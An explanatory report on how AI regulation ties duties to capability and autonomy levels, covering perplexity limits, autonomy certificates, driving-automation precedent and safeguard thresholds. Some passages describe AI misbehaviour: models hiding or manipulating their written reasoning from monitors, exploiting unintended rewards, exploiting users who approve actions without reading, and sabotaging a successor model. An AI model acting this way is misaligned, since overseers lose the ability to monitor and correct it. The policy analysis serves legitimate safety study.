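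For each of these risks, the company sets its own risk tiers. It has to define them at least partly by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It also explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Two companies can therefore set different tiers for equally capable models, and each largely assesses itself.

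If a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and finds that it is excellent at translation but useless for weapons or hacking, the company still has to carry out the assessment, because general capability brought the model under the rules. But the assessment may show that the model needs few special safeguards. The EU uses general capability only as a first filter and bases the choice of safeguards on measures of specific risks.

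### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

OpenAI wants to go further and limit general capability itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that developers should keep building smarter AI but place limits on superintelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same name, quotes their two principles: "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people," and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

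Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, the danger comes from the gap between people and AI, so no threshold for a particular skill, such as hacking, would detect it.

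A limit that moves only when a company proves its safeguards work could hold that company back for years, but only if somebody demanded real proof. Downes, who writes about education and technology, is therefore too quick to dismiss the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI has not yet specified the first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty for crossing it would be.

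Another problem is that the principle concerns how capable AI is relative to people, but perplexity, the metric OpenAI suggests for it, does not compare the two. If human capabilities grew, as Altman and Brockman hope, a model's perplexity would stay the same, and someone would have to decide separately how far to loosen the limit.

### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." For each token, take the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

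log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose that after "I," a model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, then "like" 1/2, and then "chocolate" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are about 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better.

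Developers measure this score, also called pretraining loss, on a base model. A base model has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them all on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and, for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 rows, from a Chinese blogger's article, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

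| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The seemingly small drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the new one.

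Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. If the first limit were 0.70, a company with a base model at 0.72 could train better models until one reached 0.70. It would then have to wait for the milestone before going further.

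The company could use perplexity to decide when to stop, but not when to start again. Restarting would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how easily people can follow what they are doing.

Pachocki has reasons to make monitoring the condition. OpenAI has tried not to train its models on the content of their written reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he believes this protection is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

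Perplexity has some indirect relevance to monitoring because of the last of these trends. Reasoning step by step does not lower a model's perplexity, so the score reflects what the model can do before it writes anything for a monitor to read. A falling score might therefore be a sign that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how the model works, but developers would still need to test the monitoring itself.

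### Criticism of perplexity as a shared limit

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties with Pachocki's proposal, all of which he acknowledges: companies' scores are hard to compare, a score does not correspond to any test that would tell a company what to do, perplexity does not measure progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is impossible to predict, so even an ideal model would not reach zero. Because the minimum is unknown, it is hard to say how much models could still improve below a limit such as 0.70.

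The comparison problem matters because the same limits are supposed to apply to all companies. Mowshowitz notes that different ways of splitting text into tokens produce different scores. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, and its negative logarithm is 12. If one model splits the passage into ten tokens and the other into twelve, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 1.0, although they predict the passage equally well. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

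They would also need a common test. Other companies cannot reproduce OpenAI's scores unless they can run their models on its private code, and anyone who trained a model on that code could inflate its score. Mowshowitz would still like every company to publish its scores, since they show how fast each company is advancing even if they cannot be compared across companies. Anthropic did so on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

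Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. He has three objections to using it as a limit, and the most basic is that it ignores reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, a model practices tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and gets rewards for good results. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from this stage.

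Anthropic's internal index of general capability shows that a limit on perplexity could miss large differences in capability. GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, although all three have almost the same perplexity. GPT-4.5 has a lower perplexity than any of them but scores only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. An agreed log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

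Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. He studied 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's perplexity and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by about 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress would have continued if perplexity had stayed fixed.

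If this applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. He does not think this rules out the proposal, because halving the speed might be useful or even about right. It made little difference to his results whether he measured perplexity on code or on ordinary web text. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's curve reflects models' growing focus on code rather than general progress.

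Kaplan next objects that companies could evade a limit at almost no cost by changing their training to worsen a model's score without reducing its abilities. Ivanov illustrates this with a model that never uses the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. If the model gives Z a probability of zero and the test text contains a Z, the negative logarithm of that probability is infinite, and so is the model's perplexity. The model could still excel at everything that does not require a Z. An inspector would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

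This weakness appears only when a low score can stop a company's work, which gives the company a reason to prefer a higher one. When perplexity is just a research tool, the company wants an accurate score so that it can plan its next model. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic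 also raised the concern that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models, and might then advance faster once it was lifted.

Few of these critics want to discard perplexity. Larsen and colleagues analyze a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They conclude that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development, and that a perplexity limit could be part of a larger system. Kaplan would also track the general capability of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would fill the largest gaps, but the system would lose much of the simplicity that made a single number attractive.

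### Anthropic's 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in the same month as OpenAI's proposal, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier of AI. Anthropic is already trying a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities," it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

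General capability activates this duty, but it is much narrower than OpenAI's proposed limits. During the wait, Anthropic can keep training models and use the new one for other work. The wait addresses a specific danger, full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei would like the law to make all frontier developers wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend the period substantially.

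The rule depends on how Anthropic decides that a model has advanced the frontier. o3 would have advanced it on Anthropic's capability index but not on perplexity, where GPT-4.5 already had a better score. Kaplan thinks his broader set of measures could work with Amodei's waiting period, which would at least let the rule account for reinforcement learning.

The length of the wait has drawn the sharpest criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that people would lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days. Even this overstates the delay, since Anthropic's researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but believes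 making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement.

The wait is also 14 days no matter how large the advance is. A company that reaches a new capability in four small steps would wait 56 days in total, while one that gets there in a single jump would wait only 14. Yet the single jump gives people less chance to notice new dangers along the way.

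## Attaching duties to autonomy levels

A government could also base duties on how much an AI system does without people, regardless of how capable it is. Most such proposals concern AI agents, which use a model to take actions such as searching the web, editing files or running programs. Several borrow from the levels of driving automation, which regulators already use to decide which rules apply to a car.

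### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without its user. Its five levels are named after the role the user has at each level. The user may be a person or another AI agent.

| Autonomy level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
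| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and suggests next steps | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for advice and preferences | Give feedback, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject actions and supply passwords |
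| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

The running example is a request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At Level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports. At Level 3, the agent draws up a research plan, and the user might tell it to leave out the data analysis for now. A Level 5 agent finds the literature, downloads and analyzes data, and delivers a finished report without asking the user anything.

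The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple job unsupervised. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

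The claim is strongest when a developer wants less autonomy, since the developer can always make an agent ask before acting. Developers are less free to choose more autonomy, because a weak agent left alone with a hard task will fail. Morris and colleagues' autonomy table links autonomy to capability for this reason.

Users can also undo the design by approving every request without reading it, which turns a Level 4 agent into something close to Level 5. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could take advantage of this. Other users do not know their role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

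### How an autonomy certificate would work

The five levels create no duties by themselves. Feng and colleagues suggest adding one through an autonomy certificate, which sets the highest level at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. Certification would work like this:

1. The developer chooses a level, such as Level 3, and writes an "autonomy case," a set of arguments and evidence that the agent will behave at that level and no higher.
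2. It gives the case and a private working copy of the agent to an outside certifier, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company.
3. The certifier runs its own tests. If the agent behaves as described, the certifier issues the certificate. Otherwise, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
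5. If the developer changes the model, the prompts, the tools or the environment, it has to renew the certificate, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

A certificate would help safety testers decide what to examine. They might focus on long-term planning in an agent at Level 4 or 5, and on whether an agent at Level 2 or 3 asks for help at the right moments. It would also help people who combine agents from several developers, since a group of only Level 1 agents waits for instructions and a group of only Level 5 agents is hard to steer or audit. But the proposal doesn't require developers to apply, so a law, a customer or an online platform would have to demand the certificate.

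The certifier also needs a way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation," in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a user approves or rejects its actions, then also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test makes the autonomy level depend on capability again. Suppose an agent completes 60 percent of the tasks alone, 85 percent with approvals and 95 percent with advice. It is at Level 4 if the pass mark is 80 percent, but at Level 3 if the pass mark is 90 percent. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone could get a low autonomy level because it needs a lot of help to succeed. A better test for certifying a maximum level would be whether the agent stops and waits when its user does nothing.

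Feng and colleagues also criticize developer safety policies, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, for thresholds based only on whether a model can complete certain tasks autonomously. They compare a Level 5 agent that earns money on its own with a Level 4 agent that does the same but needs one click of approval. Only the Level 5 agent might reach such a threshold, yet the two are about equally risky. This comparison is a good argument for looking more closely at how people and agents interact. It is also an argument against using the boundary between Levels 4 and 5 to trigger safeguards, because a single click can separate the two levels.

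### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to stop short of the top of the scale. Their own five levels describe how much of a computer program the AI model controls:

- In a simple processor, the model's output does not affect what the program does next.
- In a router, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote.
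- In a tool call, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
- In a multi-step agent, the model decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
- In a fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face reviewed research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports about agents. They identified 14 values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how more autonomy would affect each. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But mistakes can also compound over many steps, and anyone who hijacks the agent can reach more systems through it.

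The main reason to draw a line at the top level is security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A top-level agent writes its own code and can create breaches nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify this risk. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

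The paper shows how risks could grow with autonomy, but does not measure how fast they grow or how often they lead to harm. It therefore supports general caution better than a ban at one particular level. Feng and colleagues are a little more permissive. They think the risks of a Level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment or where human involvement would make the results worse.

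A ban would also need a more exact definition. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as those that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints," but their table of levels leaves out the constraints. A ban based on the table would cover ordinary coding assistants that write and run a short program. If the ban used the definition in the text instead, its coverage would depend on whether the constraints hold, which developers may not know in advance, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

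### One agent on three scales

Suppose an agent analyzes a company's sales figures about as well as a typical analyst. Its user decides on each step, and the agent writes a program for that step but cannot run it until the user clicks a button. The table rates this agent and three modified versions on the scale from "Levels of AGI" and on the two agent scales. The ratings on Mitchell and colleagues' scale use their table.

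| Version of the agent | Task performance (Morris and colleagues) | System's role (Mitchell and colleagues) | User's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Competent | Fully autonomous agent | Operator (Level 1) |
| Plans and finishes the work without the user | Competent | Fully autonomous agent | Observer (Level 5) |
| Uses a better model and matches the top tenth of analysts | Expert | Fully autonomous agent | Operator (Level 1) |
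| Chooses from ten preset calculations, which are enough for the job | Competent | Tool call | Operator (Level 1) |

Each change moves the agent on only one of the three scales. The original agent is at the top of one autonomy scale and the bottom of the other, so a law restricting "highly autonomous agents" would mean little unless it specified which scale to use.

In real agents, too, broad capabilities and a lack of human oversight don't always occur together. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rated ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, from their code. GPT-Academic could run any code but always consulted its user, while AutoTx had only preset tools but never consulted its user. A rule about writing code would apply to GPT-Academic, and a rule about human oversight would apply to AutoTx.

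Three researchers scored the applications. Their agreement was 0.64 overall, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was only 0.30 on which actions an agent can take, the question closest to Mitchell and colleagues' levels. Reading code is safer and takes less work than running the agent, but on this evidence it would be an unreliable basis for enforcing a ban.

### Turning autonomy levels into controls

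*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) converts Feng and colleagues' levels into practical requirements for organizations that build their own agents. The organization picks the agent's autonomy level, then scores the agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions, such as the sensitivity of its data, how many systems it can reach and whether people can undo its actions.

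The results place the agent in one of three tiers. Tier 1 calls for basic controls, such as documentation and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 can require outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and approval by the board. A Level 5 agent always goes into Tier 3, but so does any agent that scores 3 on even one dimension, because Liu and colleagues do not want low scores elsewhere to average away a serious risk. These are some of their illustrative ratings:

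| Agent | Autonomy level | Average score | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete for programmers | 1 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision support with regulated data | 1–2 | 1.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Purchases and payments | 3 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent that uses outside tools | 3 | 2.08 | 3 | 3 |
| Self-directed business agent | 5 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |

The decision-support system only advises people, yet it gets stricter controls than an agent that spends money. In ARC, high autonomy is one reason for strict controls, but a system with little autonomy can need the same controls because of the other dimensions.

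The payments agent's low tier looks like a mistake. Under the scheme's criteria, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should score 3 for "action authority," which would put it in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues gave it a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. They acknowledge that subjective scoring is one of ARC's main limitations, and in this case it determines whether an organization has to get outside validation.

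### What the driving levels say about themselves

Liu and colleagues cite the levels of driving automation as proof that a scale of this kind can serve as a basis for regulation, and Cihon and colleagues also took inspiration from them. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published the levels in 2014. The current US rules refer to the 2021 edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, usually called J3016.

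| Level | Who does what while the feature is on |
|---|---|
| 0: No automation | The driver does all the driving |
| 1: Driver assistance | The car steers or controls its speed, and the driver does the rest |
| 2: Partial automation | The car does both, but the driver watches the road and supervises |
| 3: Conditional automation | The car drives under certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when asked |
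| 4: High automation | The car drives under certain conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without help |
| 5: Full automation | The car drives anywhere a typical driver could |

One of the standard's guiding principles is to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative." It imposes no requirements, and SAE International warns against calling a feature unsafe or non-compliant because it does not meet the definition of a particular level. But SAE International expected lawmakers to use the levels, and one of the standard's stated purposes was to help them decide which vehicles a law covers.

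Three facts about J3016 matter when attaching duties to its levels. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the driving feature to do. SAE International considers it impossible to write a complete set of tests to verify the level. Poor performance or misuse therefore does not automatically change the level. For example, a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has the role of being ready to take over.

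A higher level also doesn't mean that a feature is better or more technically sophisticated. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that can handle open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A manufacturer therefore has to describe a feature by both its level and the conditions it was designed for. If a law simply required more safeguards at each higher level, the shuttle would need more of them than the car.

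### How US regulators use the levels

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the levels to decide which crashes companies must report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines each level as "coterminous" with the one in the April 2021 edition of J3016. The order applies if the driving automation system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

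| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A descriptive scale therefore helps determine a legally enforced duty, although NHTSA chose the duties itself and has changed them without changing the levels. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the 2025 version of the order dropped the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed. The order runs for three years from April 2025, so it still applied in December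 2026.

SAE International also cannot change these duties by revising J3016, because the order refers to a specific edition. NHTSA would first have to adopt the new definitions.

California uses the levels to decide which companies need a permit, but it requires other evidence before granting one. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules in 2018 that required permits for testing vehicles at Levels 3, 4 and 5 but not for testing driver assistance. Under the rules that the DMV approved in April 2026, manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, and robotaxi companies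 still need to satisfy a second state agency, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### Tesla and Level 2

Tesla's case shows what can happen when a manufacturer assigns the level that determines its duties. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla classified the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" software as Level 2 and predicted that the final version would remain at Level 2. It could therefore let customers try unfinished software on public roads without a testing permit, while companies developing driverless taxis needed one. The DMV accepted the classification at first but told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering.

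The dispute was about what Tesla intended. J3016 does not allow a company to call a Level 4 design Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising it, and NHTSA's order likewise treats a prototype automated driving system as an automated driving system. The product's name suggested that Tesla was building a car that would drive itself, but Tesla's letters described a driver-assistance feature. A regulator watching the car on the road would see the same behavior in either case.

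The software, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the US, was still at Level 2 in August 2026. Some owners were using it for 95 percent of their trips but remained legally responsible for the car, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). The Level 2 classification also means that Tesla does not have to report the software's minor crashes to NHTSA. Anyone who compares reported crashes at Level 2 with those at higher levels will therefore underestimate the number at Level 2.

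Tesla still has duties at Level 2, including reporting fatal crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla killed a man. The company's partly redacted data showed that driver assistance was on. NHTSA can also order recalls of defective equipment at any level. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks that drivers were paying attention while using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system.

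Other regulators have focused on what customers might believe. Tesla avoided a threatened sales halt in California over its marketing of Autopilot (Insurance Journal, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026). In Europe, it renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). The complaint in these cases was that the software's name promised more than Level 2, and neither case depended on moving the software to another level.

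### Why Britain wrote its own test

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published a joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022. They used the SAE levels to explain the technology but recommended a separate legal test for self-driving, mainly because the law has to settle who is to blame. If a car is legally driving itself, the person in the driver's seat should not face prosecution for how it drives, and a manufacturer's description of its own product is a weak basis for that immunity.

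Level 3 was a particular problem because, under J3016, the person does not have to supervise the car but should still notice an obvious failure, such as broken suspension, even without a warning. The Law Commissions thought it unreasonable to tell people they could stop watching the road and then rely on them to react to such events. They would require a self-driving car to be safe without anyone monitoring it. The car could signal for a person to take over, but the signal would have to be clear and leave enough time to respond.

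The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 turned this approach into law. A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it has a feature that was designed to let it travel autonomously and that can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the vehicle's equipment is in control and that no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government decides whether a vehicle passes, and must publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Once the government authorizes a vehicle, a company becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offenses while the feature is on.

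Suppose a manufacturer designs a car to drive itself around a city and stop safely without help, but the car often runs red lights. It is still at Level 4 under J3016, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the car to do, but it would fail the British test. Tesla's supervised software would fail too, however well it drove, because it requires a person to watch the road.

The Act needs detailed regulations before it can take full effect. In June 2025, the government said it was aiming for that to happen in the second half of 2027 and would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, Britain's test was not yet fully in operation in December 2026, so there is much less experience with it than with the American use of the SAE levels.

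### What the precedent supports

The American rules are evidence for basing duties on a descriptive scale. NHTSA could use existing categories, and companies already knew which one their products were in. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 suits this purpose well because it is where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the car. A well-chosen autonomy level for AI agents could similarly mark the point where a company can no longer assume that a user is checking the agent's work.

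But regulators have used the levels this way mainly to decide what a rule covers. A wrong classification under NHTSA's order might mean the regulator misses some crash reports. Allowing a driverless car onto the road, or excusing the person inside from prosecution, has much more serious consequences, and California and Britain both require evidence of safety beyond the level for those decisions. A regulator could likewise use an autonomy certificate to choose which agents to examine, but the certificate could not show that an agent is safe.

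The driving levels are based on the assumption that the person in the car wants to arrive safely, so keeping that person involved is a safeguard. With an AI agent, the person involved may be the attacker, so keeping them involved is not necessarily a safeguard.

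## Whether description and safeguards need separate definitions

Choosing safeguards is harder than deciding which cars a rule covers, because the scale has to rank systems by danger. People who want separate definitions argue that a general scale of capability or autonomy can't do this.

### When a level can serve as a threshold

A level can serve as the threshold for a safeguard only if the systems that need the safeguard are exactly the ones at or above that level. This condition has two halves:

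- Every system that needs the safeguard is at or above the level. Otherwise the rule misses dangerous systems.
- Every system at or above the level needs the safeguard. Otherwise the rule restricts harmless ones.

Choosing a different threshold doesn't always help. Suppose system Ash is at level 2 and needs a lockdown, while system Birch is at level 4 and does not. A threshold at level 2 locks down both. A threshold at level 3 or 4 locks down Birch but not Ash, which is wrong for both, and a threshold at level 5 locks down neither. One pair in the wrong order rules out every threshold on the scale. More accurate testing would not help, since both ratings may already be correct.

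A single scale works for several safeguards only if any system that needs a stricter safeguard also needs all the milder ones. Suppose one system needs only a filter for questions about pathogens, and another needs only a filter for hacking requests. If lawmakers attach the pathogen filter to level 3 and the hacking filter to level 4, the second system has to be at level 4 to get its hacking filter, so it also gets a pathogen filter it doesn't need. If they reverse the order, the first system gets a hacking filter it doesn't need.

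Few real thresholds would meet the condition perfectly, so it matters how often a threshold is wrong and how much harm the mistakes do. A rule that only requires more testing can be acceptable even with many false alarms, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than an unnecessary ban. The threshold for such a rule has to meet only the first half of the condition, while the threshold for a rule that keeps a system off the market has to meet both halves.

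### A narrow system with one dangerous skill

A program that designs dangerous viruses better than 90% of specialists but can do nothing else would be an Expert Narrow system on the scale Morris and colleagues proposed in "Levels of AGI." The chess computer Deep Blue is one level higher, at Virtuoso Narrow, yet it needs no safeguards, while the virus program needs strict security. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives chess-playing bots as its example of ASL-1, the lowest of the company's AI Safety Levels. Any safeguard threshold on the narrow scale that covers the virus program would therefore also cover Deep Blue.

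A defender of the scale could rate each field separately, which would put the virus program at the top in biology and leave the chess program unrated. But a biology level is already close to a dangerous-capability threshold, and it may still be too broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which the model studied a small set of measurements of RNA sequences, then had to predict how well other sequences would work and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Opus 4.8's predictions beat the 90th-percentile human score, but its designs did not beat the 75th percentile on average.

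If a safeguard depended on a single biology level, someone would have to decide whether this model was at the 90th percentile or below the 75th. The choice matters because designing new sequences is closer to making a weapon than ranking existing ones is. Even the design score is only a warning sign, because Anthropic treats the skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences in practice.

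### A capable model in a restricted release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave it only to a small number of partners, mainly for defending computer systems. A month later, it released Opus 4.8 to the public. Opus 4.8 was less capable overall, but Anthropic had to consider additional risks because so many more organizations would use it. For example, a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments. A rule that assigned safeguards by capability alone would have ranked Mythos Preview as the greater concern for every risk.

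This example is weaker than the virus program, because restricting access is itself a safeguard. If a company restricts a model because of its high level, the level has served its purpose, and citing the restricted model as evidence that the level was unnecessary would be circular. Some safeguards also don't depend on who has access. A thief would rather steal the stronger model, whether or not the public can use it, so capability is a reasonable guide to how well a company should protect the weights.

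Capability is a much poorer guide to the safeguards that apply during use. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had different safeguards in its ordinary release than in its program for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lets the company give trusted users a version of a model with fewer built-in restrictions if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provide equivalent assurance.

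### The same model with different access

Two copies of the same model can need different safeguards. Suppose one answers employees' questions in a chat window, while the other can edit the code that trains the company's next model. Both would get the same score on any benchmark, but only the second could plant a flaw in its successor. The second copy therefore needs code review and close monitoring that would be pointless for the first.

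Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has a threshold for this danger, and it depends only partly on capability. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate capacity" for working toward goals by itself and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The policy calls its triggers "capability or usage" thresholds, and the name fits this one because a company can push a model over the threshold by giving it more access.

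The threshold applied to Mythos Preview and to some of Anthropic's earlier models. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, partly to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic had never done such a review before an internal release.

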